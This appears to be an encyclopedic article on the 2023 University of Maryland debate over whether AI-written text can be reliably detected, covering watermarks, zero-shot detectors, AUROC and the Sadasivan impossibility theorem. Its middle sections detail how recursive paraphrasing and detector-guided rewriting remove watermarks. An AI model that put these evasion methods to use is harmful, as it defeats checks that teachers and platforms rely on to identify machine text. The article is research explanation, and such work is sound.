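# The University of Maryland dispute over whether AI-generated text can be reliably detected

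## The research groups, the detectors and how detection is measured

In 2023, three research groups in the University of Maryland's computer science department disagreed about whether anyone can reliably tell a language model's text from a person's. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, teachers, publishers and social media companies wanted software that could spot its output. One group concluded that such software was very unlikely ever to be reliable. Another had just designed a detection method and went on to defend it. The third accepted the first group's mathematics but disputed its conclusion.

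### Who published what

Tom Goldstein's group published first, in January 2023. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a way to watermark text by adding a statistical pattern as the model generates it. Readers can't see the pattern, but a program given the rule behind it can detect it.

On 17 March, Soheil Feizi and four graduate students posted *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that detectors, including the new watermark, "are not reliable in practical scenarios". Detectors missed much of the AI text they ran through a small paraphrasing program. They also proved a theorem that limits how well even the best possible detector can perform once models write enough like people.

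The third group included Souradip Chakraborty, Amrit Singh Bedi, Furong Huang and Dinesh Manocha. On 10 April, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) responded to the theorem in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, arguing that detection is nearly always possible if the detector has enough text. Goldstein's group responded to the paraphrasing experiments in June with *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which reported that rewriting weakens the watermark but that it can still be detected in a long enough passage.

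The university publicised the disagreement in a news story of 30 May 2023, *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*, which set Feizi's view beside Huang's. Feizi said that nobody could reliably attribute "a random sentence" to a human or a machine. Huang's colleagues recommended judging whole paragraphs or documents, or everything that a suspected bot account has posted. So the two sides were partly talking about different tasks. A second university story, *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, added the view of Goldstein, who preferred watermarks because they are very unlikely to produce false accusations. By then the January paper had won an Outstanding Paper Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

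The groups seem to have stayed on friendly terms. Feizi, Huang, Manocha and Goldstein all belonged to the same campus machine learning centre, which Goldstein directed, and in October 2023 Geiping wrote a survey of the debate with members of the third group.

### Four kinds of detector

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, the survey by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), sorts detectors by whether they require preparation while the model is writing. Post-hoc detectors, which include trained classifiers and zero-shot statistical tests, require none and judge a finished text on its own. Retrieval and watermarking require preparation that only the company or person running the model can do.

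A trained classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples of human and AI text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released one on 31 January 2023, a few days after the watermark paper. Its training data paired human and AI texts on the same topic. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of AI texts in a deliberately hard test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human texts. OpenAI also warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. The company withdrew it on 20 July, citing its low accuracy.

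Zero-shot tests need no training and look for a statistical trace that models leave in their text. The best known in 2023 was *DetectGPT*, from Stanford University (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023). A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so changing a few words usually makes the model rate it as less likely. Small changes to human text can move the probability either way. A second model blanks out two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps, and repeats this to make up to 100 altered copies. The detector compares the original's log probability with the average for the copies. A large drop suggests that a machine wrote the text. The test works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and ChatGPT's interface did not supply these.

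Besides its work on watermarks, Goldstein's group later built a zero-shot detector called Binoculars. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with simpler tests, which treat improbable text as human. If a model is asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, its answer will look improbable to any program that has not seen the request. Binoculars therefore divides the text's improbability under one model by a baseline, which is how improbable a second, closely related model's predictions are to the first at the same points in the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it as machine text.

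Retrieval is closer to a plagiarism check. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that a company store everything its model writes and let outsiders submit a suspicious text for comparison. The search compares meaning as well as wording, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. They tested it on a database of 15 million generated texts. Retrieval does not depend on how human the writing sounds, but it can only recognise text from the model whose outputs are stored.

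Goldstein told the University of Maryland that watermarking could succeed in the real world only if companies like OpenAI cooperated on a standard implementation.

### How the green-list watermark works

The watermark of January 2023 needs no retraining of the model. It changes one step, the choice of the next token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary (typically 50,000 or more) a score, as it would anyway.
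2. A program converts the previous token into a number with a fixed formula, a hash function, and uses that number to start a random number generator. The same previous token always gives the same starting number.
3. The generator picks a fraction γ of the vocabulary. These tokens are the green list for this one position, and all the others are red.
4. The program adds a constant δ to each green token's score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

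In the simplest version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered, the program forbids red tokens outright. This makes the mark very strong, but it can also stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The bonus δ avoids most of that damage. With δ = 2, each green token's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to about 88%. But if "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, the combined share of its rivals only grows from 0.1% to about 0.7%, even if they are all green. The mark therefore appears mainly where the model has several plausible words to choose from.

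Checking a text does not require the model at all. Anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the green list at each position and count how many tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about γ of the time. The z-score measures how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the number of tokens in the text. If γ = 0.25 and the text has 200 tokens, unmarked writing should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A count of 100 gives z = 50/6.1, or about 8.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest declaring a watermark when z exceeds 4, which in theory happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A text of this length would exceed that threshold with 75 green tokens.

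The z-score depends heavily on the length of the text. If half the tokens are still green but the text is only 48 tokens long, the count is 24 against an expected 12, with a standard deviation of 3, so z is exactly 4, on the borderline. At 800 tokens, the same half-green text scores about 16. Much of Goldstein's later defence relies on this growth, because a rewrite that leaves only a faint excess of green tokens can still be detectable if the text is long enough.

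In tests on texts of about 200 tokens, with γ = 0.25 and the threshold at 4, the detector caught 72.9% of watermarked texts at δ = 1, 99.4% at δ = 2 and all of them at δ = 5. A larger δ also distorts the model's choice of words more, which limits how high an operator can set it. These runs produced no false positives, but each involved only about 500 texts, far too few to confirm the theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000. The theory treats tokens as independent draws, but repetition breaks this assumption because a word pair that happens to be green counts as green every time it recurs. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" proposes counting each pair only once.

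Most of the texts the detector missed were predictable. In one case the model reproduced a memorized local sports report nearly word for word, and the z-score was −1.13. Such misses are hard to avoid, because a watermark can't be added to a passage that has only one plausible wording.

The January paper also estimated how much editing it would take to remove the watermark. For a text of 1,000 tokens under the strict version, with half the vocabulary green, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens as destructively as possible can create at most 400 red tokens. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of about 6.3. But the calculation assumes the other 800 tokens stay in place, and a paraphrasing program may move or replace them.

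An operator can also mix a secret key into the hash so that outsiders cannot rebuild the lists. This makes the watermark harder to remove or forge, but anyone who wants a text checked must ask whoever holds the key.

### False positives, true positives and AUROC

Every detector described here gives a text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

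AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Mitchell and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 for DetectGPT on news articles, depending on which model had written them.

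A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still be unsafe for a school to use. A teacher might have 210 essays, 200 written by students and 10 by a model. One detector might give its ten highest scores to student essays, the next ten to the AI essays, and the lowest 190 to the remaining student essays. Each AI essay then outranks 190 of the 200 student essays, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the teacher cannot catch any AI essay without also wrongly accusing ten students. A second detector might rank nine AI essays above every student essay and the tenth above half of them. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but the teacher can catch nine of the ten AI essays without accusing any student.

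The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many of the essays are AI-written, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and that OpenAI's published rates apply. Its classifier would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones, so about three out of four accused students would be innocent. The watermark's theoretical rate is about one false accusation per 33,000 human essays.

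For this reason Krishna and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 1% for every detector they tested, and remarked that even 1% is probably too high in practice. The detection rates look much less impressive than the AUROCs. On unaltered text from GPT-2, an old and fairly weak model, DetectGPT caught 70.3%, OpenAI's classifier 21.6%, the commercial detector GPTZero 13.9% and the watermark 100%. On text from the much larger GPT-3.5, DetectGPT caught nothing at 1%, so the researchers had to report its results at 20% false positives instead. Hans and colleagues used a stricter 0.01%, where Binoculars still caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in their tests. They also found that below 1% false positives a detector's AUROC often did not correlate with how much it caught.

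Independent testing supports the worry about thresholds and also found a weakness in Binoculars. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, ran twelve detectors on a shared collection of more than six million generated texts. ZeroGPT's false positive rate never fell below 16.9% at any threshold they tried. Binoculars did best at low false positive rates, but it caught only 0.1% of news articles that the model Mistral generated with a common setting that discourages repeated words, even with 5% false positives allowed. Accepting a threshold because it looks plausible is also risky. In RAID's figures, reproduced in *Who Writes What* (2025), the detector Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 47.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95.

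Researchers have since moved to stricter limits on false positives. *NormDetect* (2026) compares seventeen detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which it sets using 3,000 human-written documents. That is still a small sample for this purpose, because 0.1% of 3,000 is three documents.

The 2023 Maryland papers appeared before this practice became standard. Sadasivan and colleagues reported accuracy for the watermark, AUROC for DetectGPT, and the true positive rate at 1% false positives for one of OpenAI's older classifiers. In their June reply, Kirchenbauer and colleagues mainly used AUROC for text rewritten by machines, but for text rewritten by people they reported how many tokens the detector needed at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Some of the two groups' best-known results therefore cannot be compared directly.

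## Does a watermark survive rewriting? The two groups' experiments

Rewriting can weaken a green-list watermark because each green list depends on the token before it. If a paraphraser replaces one word, the detector usually loses the evidence at that position and the next. If the paraphraser leaves several original words in a row, the green tokens among them still count. The two Maryland groups tested how much of the watermark survives in texts of different lengths with different amounts of rewriting.

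### Feizi's group: short texts, rewritten up to five times

Sadasivan and colleagues began with two small programs that paraphrase one sentence at a time. On 100 watermarked news passages, the detector's accuracy fell from 97% to 80% with one program and to 57% with the other. By June 2023 they had added DIPPER, a much larger model that Krishna and colleagues had built to paraphrase whole passages, and recursive paraphrasing, in which the model rewrites its own output several times.

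The 2025 journal version has the fullest results. Two open models from Meta, OPT-1.3B and OPT-13B, wrote watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. Either DIPPER or LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an ordinary chat model, then rewrote each passage up to five times. Before rewriting, the detector caught more than 99% of the watermarked passages at a false positive rate of 1%. After one round it caught 80.7% or 54.6%, depending on the paraphraser, and after five rounds it caught less than 20%. When the attacker could also consult the detector and keep whichever version scored lowest, detection fell below 10% in every setting the group tried. Five rounds with DIPPER took about 36 seconds per passage.

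An attack would prove little if it ruined the text, so the group paid crowd workers to compare 20 watermarked passages with their rewrites. For preserving the content, 70% of the ratings for DIPPER and 83% for LLaMA-2 were 4 or 5 out of 5. For grammar and general quality, the figures were 89% and 88%. Rewriting had almost no effect on accuracy in a question-answering test, which stayed at 97% with LLaMA-2 and fell to 95.5% with DIPPER.

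Sadasivan and colleagues call the loss of quality slight, but the averages hide a larger loss in the later rounds, which are the ones that defeat the watermark. By the fifth DIPPER rewrite, only 61% of the content ratings were 4 or 5, and in 17.5% of them the worker judged that most of the information was gone. For LLaMA-2, the figures were 80% and 8.3%. Even a rating of 4 allows small factual errors. In one published example, DIPPER changed an operation on a patient's appendix into the removal of "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths". A student or journalist would have to check every line for such errors, though a spammer might not care.

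The group ran the same kind of attack on other detectors. The table gives true positive rates at 1% false positives for text written by Llama-2-13B and rewritten by the smaller 7B model. The watermark tested here is a different design, from Stanford, that leaves the model's overall choice of words statistically unchanged.

| Detector | No rewriting | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford watermark | 98.8% | 53.2% | 26.4% |
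| Simple likelihood test | 99.2% | 65.2% | 47.6% |
| DetectGPT (best variant) | 61.2% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Longformer classifier | 77.2% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| OpenAI's older RoBERTa-large classifier | 64.8% | 60.0% | 52.4% |

The watermark detector is near the top before paraphrasing but falls below both trained classifiers afterward. This is probably because the paraphraser is also a language model, so the classifiers can still detect its output as machine-written, while the watermark detector relies on what remains of the original wording. The classifiers still aren't a safe alternative. On Kafkai, a collection of marketing and technology articles, OpenAI's classifier detected 0.6% of GPT-2's texts even before paraphrasing.

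DetectGPT did worst. On news text from GPT-2, its AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.587 after a light paraphrase, and to 0.202 when the attacker could choose among ten paraphrases. A value that far below 0.5 means DetectGPT usually rated the chosen AI texts as more human than the human ones.

The figures for retrieval depend on the version of the paper. Krishna and colleagues had complained that the first version reached its "pessimistic conclusion" without considering retrieval, and Feizi's group then tested it. In the June 2023 version, the retrieval detector recognised all of 100 stored passages after one rewrite but only 25% after five. A larger test in the 2024 revision found about 60% accuracy after repeated rewriting. The journal version gives "below 60%", and close to 50% when the attacker picks the best of the five rewrites. The larger test is the better guide, and it shows a much smaller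 loss than the earlier drop to 25%. These figures are not directly comparable with the watermark's, because they are accuracies, not true positive rates at a fixed 1% false positive rate.

Some older numbers also remain in the journal version's introduction. Sadasivan and colleagues write there that OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier fell from 100% to 60%, but their detailed results for GPT-2 news text show 92.5% after one paraphrase and 79.2% when the paraphrase was chosen from ten. The paper's tone changed as well. Sadasivan and colleagues added the subtitle "Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks", and in the new abstract they write of "potential vulnerabilities" and detectors' "varying sensitivities".

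### Goldstein's group: longer texts, rewritten once

In their June 2023 reply, Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed that rewriting weakens the watermark and measured how much text a detector then needs. They had GPT-3.5 and DIPPER each paraphrase watermarked texts, and they pasted watermarked passages into longer human-written documents. They also had 14 paid graduate students rewrite passages to try to remove the watermark.

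After a machine rewrite, the detector's AUROC was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. The students' rewrites were harder to detect, requiring about 800 tokens, or some 600 words, on average. But that was at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a thousand times stricter than the 1% in Feizi's tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute the result to names, stock phrases and other short runs of the original words, which tend to remain even when someone is trying to change everything. However, an average over 14 people does not show how well the most thorough of them did, and a determined cheat may be more like that person.

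Pasting creates a different problem because the surrounding human text dilutes the watermark. Take a document of 1,000 tokens in which 900 are human and 100 come from a watermarked model, with γ = 0.25 and half of the model's tokens green. The whole document should contain about 275 green tokens against an expected 250, which gives a z-score of only 1.8. The 100 marked tokens alone would score 5.8. The group therefore also tested detectors that search a long document for its most suspicious stretch. The more stretches a detector examines, the more likely it is to find a high score by chance, so it needs a higher threshold.

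Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran the same attacks against retrieval, DetectGPT and RADAR, a classifier trained in competition with a paraphraser that tries to fool it. The watermark benefited most clearly from additional text, because its detector counts a known pattern and longer text gives it more to count. DetectGPT and RADAR have no such pattern and look for the general character of machine writing. Retrieval works better against paraphrasing than against pasting machine text into a human document, because a mostly human document may not resemble anything in the database.

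### Why length matters

If p is the share of tokens that are still green after rewriting, the z-score from the previous section can take this form:

z = (p − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)) × √T

The rewriter controls p. The length of the text, T, enters through its square root, so four times as much text doubles the score.

Suppose that γ = 0.25 and that rewriting has lowered the share of green tokens to 32.5%. A 200-token text would then have 65 green tokens, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is 2.4, which is below a detection threshold of 4. An 800-token text rewritten just as thoroughly would have 260 green tokens, compared with an expected 200. The standard deviation is about 12.2, so z is 4.9 and the watermark would still be detected.

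By the same formula, the amount of text needed for detection quadruples each time rewriting halves the excess of green tokens over 25%. At a green share of 32.5%, the text reaches z = 4 at about 530 tokens. If another round of rewriting lowers the share to 28.75%, it takes about 2,130. Halving the excess again would require more than 8,500 tokens, longer than most essays and news articles. Once the share is back at 25%, the test can't detect the watermark at any length.

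### How far the results conflict

The two groups' results barely conflict where their test conditions overlap. Both groups rewrote watermarked texts of a few hundred tokens once, and Feizi's group still caught 80.7% or 54.6% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Goldstein's group reported AUROC instead. If the scores of human and rewritten texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean catching about 20% of the AI texts at that false positive rate, and 0.9 would mean about 30%. This conversion is rough, because real scores are less regular and the groups used different models and settings. But after one round of rewriting, the results from Feizi's group look no worse for the watermark than those from Goldstein's group, even though an AUROC above 0.9 sounds better than missing up to 45% of the texts.

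The groups also assumed different attackers, though neither gave the attacker the secret key. Feizi's lowest figures are for an attacker who can submit drafts to the detector and see the scores. That is realistic for a public checking website but much less so for a tool that a company keeps to itself. The machine rewrites in Goldstein's tests used no such feedback.

Both groups also assumed that the attacker has a capable paraphraser that adds no watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues explain that such an attacker might still use the watermarked model because it may be stronger or better suited to the task, while a weaker model is good enough for rewording. That seems right, and it limits what any one company can achieve by watermarking its own output.

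The two groups' experiments differ most in the number of rewrites. Feizi's group rewrote texts up to five times but stopped at about 300 tokens and left longer texts to "future work". Goldstein's group tested longer texts, but every machine rewrite in its paper and appendices is a single pass. Neither group repeatedly rewrote long texts, so neither tested the length argument against the recursive attack.

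The 2023 data allow a rough guess at what it would have shown. In the June version, after five rounds of DIPPER, the watermark detector had a true positive rate of 15% at 1% false positives and an AUROC of 0.679. The guess again assumes that detector scores follow bell curves, and also that passages are 300 tokens long and the leftover mark runs evenly through the text. Based on the 15% rate, the detector would catch half of the texts at about 1,000 tokens. Based on the AUROC, it would need about 3,800. These estimates should agree. Since they don't, the leftover mark is probably uneven, with some passages keeping a good deal of it and others almost none. If so, extra length would help the detector catch some heavily rewritten documents but not others.

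*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) has since set up the missing combination to test a new detector. It uses a green-list watermark with γ = 0.25, texts of 300 to 1,500 tokens and up to eight successive paraphrases. The detector receives one text at a time, much as a teacher would, without access to the other versions.

### Evidence from outside Maryland

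Another team, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that under certain assumptions an attacker can always remove any watermark without much loss of quality. They also removed three text watermarks in practice, including Maryland's. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is good, even without being able to write one as good, and that a prompt has many good answers which can be reached by gradual changes. The attack has to preserve quality but not meaning, so it could change an essay's argument and still count as a success. That is an easier goal than the one Feizi's group set itself.

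In *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) describe their implementation as a "proof of concept" that is neither perfect nor very efficient. Their graph of the Maryland watermark's falling z-score averages only 12 samples.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, then tested the assumptions on a larger scale. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) generated 270 texts with three watermarks, again including Maryland's, from prompts such as a request for a 500-word news article. They repeatedly applied edits that ranged from changing single words to rewriting the whole document. The attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average, but the success rate dropped to 10.5% when human reviewers checked whether the text had kept its quality. Part of the problem was the automatic judges of quality, the best of which reached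 an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of only 77.4% against human judgments.

Of the experiments with a published success rate, this is probably the closest to repeated rewriting of longer texts, since 500 words is around 650 tokens. It favours Goldstein's side, with some reservations. The 26.1% is an average across light and heavy edits, and across the Maryland watermark and two others. The attack also used an unreliable automatic judge to accept or reject changes, whereas Feizi's group let the paraphraser run and assessed the damage afterwards. Harel-Canada and colleagues also report that in 4,555 tests, language models always identified which of two starting texts an edited text had come from. This is weak evidence that watermarks survive, because a text can keep its subject and structure after losing its green tokens.

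Results from 2026 are less favorable to the defenders. *SAMark* (2026) compares a new watermark with ten existing ones and reports that most of the ten lose their detectable signal under extreme paraphrasing while the new one keeps it. Researchers who propose a new watermark have an interest in finding that its rivals fail. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) is harder to discount because the researchers report the weakness of their own scheme. The scheme combines green lists with a record of how a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its internal parts for each token, processed the text. A single paraphrase by a fairly small open model cut the detection rate to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another, with at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without the watermark wrongly flagged.

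## Is reliable detection impossible in principle? The theorem and the replies

The rewriting experiments tested particular detectors, so a better design might still have caught the rewritten text. Sadasivan and colleagues also wanted a result that would cover every possible detector. Their theorem sets an upper limit on any detector's performance that depends only on how much a model's writing differs from human writing.

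### The theorem

The theorem treats the model as a probability distribution M over all possible texts and human writers as another distribution, H. For any set of texts E, M(E) is the chance that a text from the model falls in that set, and H(E) is the chance that a human text does. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the two chances that any set can produce:

TV(M, H) = max |M(E) − H(E)|, over all sets of texts E

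Suppose that AI-written and human-written product reviews differ in only one respect: 55% of the AI reviews mention the price, compared with 45% of the human ones. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.1. It would be 0 if the two kinds of review were identical, and 1 if no review could have come from both sources.

A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. Its true positive rate is M's probability for that set, and its false positive rate is H's. The gap between them can't exceed the largest gap there is, so

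true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The rest of the proof is a short integral. If x is the false positive rate, the curve that AUROC measures can't rise above x + TV, and it can't rise above 1 either. The area under it is therefore at most

∫₀¹ min(x + TV, 1) dx = (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.1 this comes to 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. The first inequality is more useful when false accusations must be rare. Catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89.

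| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

These are ceilings, and even the best detector may not reach them. In the review example, a detector can usefully check only whether the review mentions the price, which gives an AUROC of 0.55, below the ceiling of 0.595.

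Nobody in the dispute rejects this mathematics. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result about the errors of statistical tests. But the theorem implies that detection is hopeless only if TV is small, and nothing in the theorem suggests that it is. Feizi's group therefore needed a separate premise, that language models' writing comes closer to human writing as the models improve.

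### The evidence that better models write more like people

Nobody can calculate the TV between a real model's texts and human texts, because there are too many possible texts, but the first inequality gives a lower bound. If a detector catches 70% of AI texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.6.

Sadasivan and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of GPT-2 models of different sizes from human text, and used the classifiers' success to estimate the distance between the two. The estimates fell as the models grew. In a similar test of GPT-3 models, the estimates also mostly fell with size, although one model, Babbage, was an exception.

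This is fairly weak support for the premise. A classifier's success gives only a minimum for TV, so a falling estimate might mean either that the distance has shrunk or that the classifier is missing more of it. The choice of models also matters, because GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 learned only to predict the next token of existing text, which pushes a model towards writing as people do. Developers train chatbots further to be helpful and clear, which may push them away from ordinary human writing.

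### Chakraborty's reply: collect more samples

The ceiling of 0.595 applies to a detector given only one text. Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out that an investigator often has many texts from the same source. Their main example is a Twitter account that might be a bot, whose earlier posts anyone can collect and judge together.

With 100 reviews from one account, a machine would mention the price about 55 times and a person about 45 times, each with a standard deviation of about 5. These averages are two standard deviations apart, which raises the AUROC from 0.55 to about 0.92. Catching 90% of machine accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of human accounts would take about 320 reviews per account.

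The general result concerns the distance between whole collections of n samples. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TV(Mⁿ, Hⁿ) = 1 − exp(−nI + o(n))

Here Mⁿ and Hⁿ are the distributions of n texts from the model and from people. The constant I, the Chernoff information, measures how quickly samples reveal which of two distributions they came from, and o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible next to n. Unless the two distributions are identical, I is above zero and enough samples will tell them apart. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that reaching an AUROC of a requires a number of samples on the order of

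(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − a))

A total variation distance (TV) ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many samples. If 50.5% of AI reviews and 49.5% of human reviews mentioned the price, the investigator would need about 32,500 reviews to reach the same 90%.

The 1/TV² rule overestimates how many reviews are needed for some kinds of difference. If one AI review in ten instead contained a phrase that no person would ever write, TV would again be 0.1, but 22 reviews would be enough for a 90% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, with no false positives. The rule describes the harder case, in which the model writes the same things people do, only at different frequencies.

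A larger problem is the assumption that the samples are independent draws from a general human distribution, which one person's reviews are not. Someone who happens to mention the price in 55% of their reviews looks exactly like the machine, and collecting more of their reviews only strengthens the detector's wrong result. A bot's operator can also make detection harder by having a person write half of the account's reviews, which halves the difference and raises the number of reviews needed from 320 to about 1,300.

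Detection is harder still for essays, because a teacher usually has only one. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that detection also improves with the length of a single text, and they report tests on news, encyclopedia passages and film reviews that support this. But the words of an essay share an author, a subject and a style, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand independent samples. The paper includes a second bound for samples that depend on one another. In their October 2023 survey, Chakraborty, Ghosal and others acknowledge that the many-samples argument suits a social media account better than a single essay.

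### Goldstein's group: models do not imitate a random person

Goldstein's group disputed the theorem's premise in June 2023. It read the theorem as being about distinguishing a model from a randomly chosen member of some population, such as Twitter users, and as assuming that developers train models to imitate such a person. The group doubted that developers do this, because standard training tends to produce more predictable text than people write, and customers usually want factual answers in a polished professional voice, unlike most online posts. It also argued that even a model that perfectly imitated one person's writing would stand out from the population as a whole.

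In their revision of 28 June, Sadasivan and colleagues answered that H can describe one person's writing instead of a whole population's, and the same inequality then applies to that person. If the TV between a model's text and one student's writing is at most 0.1, a detector that catches 60% of the model's essays must wrongly flag at least 50% of the student's.

This answer works, but it changes what the theorem is about. The original worry was that future models' writing would become hard to distinguish from human writing in general. The revised argument requires only that a model write like some people, which is much easier to believe. It also leads to a weaker conclusion, that a detector could perform well on average and still be useless, or harmful, for those people.

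The other objection from Goldstein's group was that a watermark keeps the distributions apart however well the model writes. Most prompts have a huge number of good answers. Two mathematicians can prove the same theorem by the same steps but word the proof differently. A watermark steers the model towards some of these wordings and away from others, leaving plenty of good text to choose from. The separation can be nearly complete. The January 2023 tests detected 99.4% of watermarked texts with almost no false positives expected, which implies a TV of about 0.99 or more between those texts and unmarked writing.

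Feizi's group replied that paraphrasing can undo this separation. The detector must then distinguish the paraphraser's versions of a passage from versions that people would write with the same meaning. If these two distributions are close, the theorem limits the detector again, whatever watermark the first model used. This is correct in principle, and Goldstein's group accepted the logic. But they said that nobody had demonstrated a paraphraser whose output was that close to human writing, and that even ChatGPT left traces of the watermark when it rewrote the output of a much weaker model. Whether paraphrasing defeats detection in practice therefore depends on how good real paraphrasers are, which only rewriting experiments can show.

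### The exchange over pseudorandomness

The two groups also disagreed over whether any existing difference between human and AI text counts, or only one that a detector can find. Goldstein's group held that the difference exists and that detectors fail because they don't know the rule behind the machine's choices.

A computer chooses tokens using a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. If the seed has 64 binary digits, a given model can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different answers to a given prompt, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. A 300-token answer with two plausible choices at each position could take 2³⁰⁰ forms, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a person would almost never write one of the texts that the model can produce. The set of those texts has probability 1 under M and almost 0 under H, so TV is close to 1 and the theorem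 puts almost no limit on detection.

Sadasivan and colleagues accepted that this set exists but argued that no practical detector could recognise it. They proved a second theorem, for detectors that run in polynomial time, which means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For these,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 + ε

TV is now the distance that would hold if the model used true randomness, and ε is a correction that becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. The reasoning relies on the definition of a secure pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient program can tell from true randomness. If a detector did noticeably better because the model's choices were only pseudorandom, someone could test any sequence of numbers by having the model write with them and giving the text to the detector. This would efficiently distinguish pseudorandom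 numbers from random ones, which contradicts the definition.

The second theorem answers the objection for a detector without inside information. It doesn't apply to a company that knows the seed, since the company could regenerate the text and compare. It also doesn't cover every random number generator in use, because many programs sample text with fast generators that aren't guaranteed to be secure.

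A watermark detector has inside information because it knows the hash function and any secret key. The exchange therefore left the groups' positions closer than their papers' titles suggest. If the model's ordinary word choices look human, only someone with the key can use the hidden patterns in its text to detect it, and only if the original wording survives.

### From "impossibility" to "hardness"

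Feizi's group softened its description of the theorem over the next two years. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues called it an "impossibility result". In the 2024 revision they described the link between AUROC and TV as a way to study the "fundamental hardness" of detection. In the 2025 journal version, whose new subtitle puts the stress tests first, they offered a "theoretical framework" that gives insight into "fundamental challenges".

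The inequality stayed the same, and the later wording fits it better. The bound permits an AUROC of 0.994 when TV is 0.89, so it can't establish by itself that detection is impossible. The word "impossibility" described what would follow if the premise about future models came true.

### Have newer models become harder to detect?

The detectors' results can be used to test the premise, because a detector's accuracy sets a minimum for TV. Binoculars, from Goldstein's group, caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with almost no false positives, so the TV between ChatGPT's writing and the human writing in those tests was at least about 0.9. ChatGPT was far more capable than GPT-2, yet its unedited text was still close to the maximum distance from human text.

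Results from Feizi's group support the same conclusion. The simple likelihood test caught 99.2% of unedited Llama-2-13B text, which implies a TV of at least 0.98. After five rewrites, OpenAI's older classifier still caught 52.4%, which implies a TV of at least 0.51. The theorem's ceiling therefore can't explain why DetectGPT did so badly on the same rewrites.

Both minimums apply only to the collections that the researchers tested. A detector may use any difference between the two sets of texts, including differences in format or subject that would not appear in a classroom. A detector may also do well with one model and badly with another, as Binoculars did in the RAID tests.

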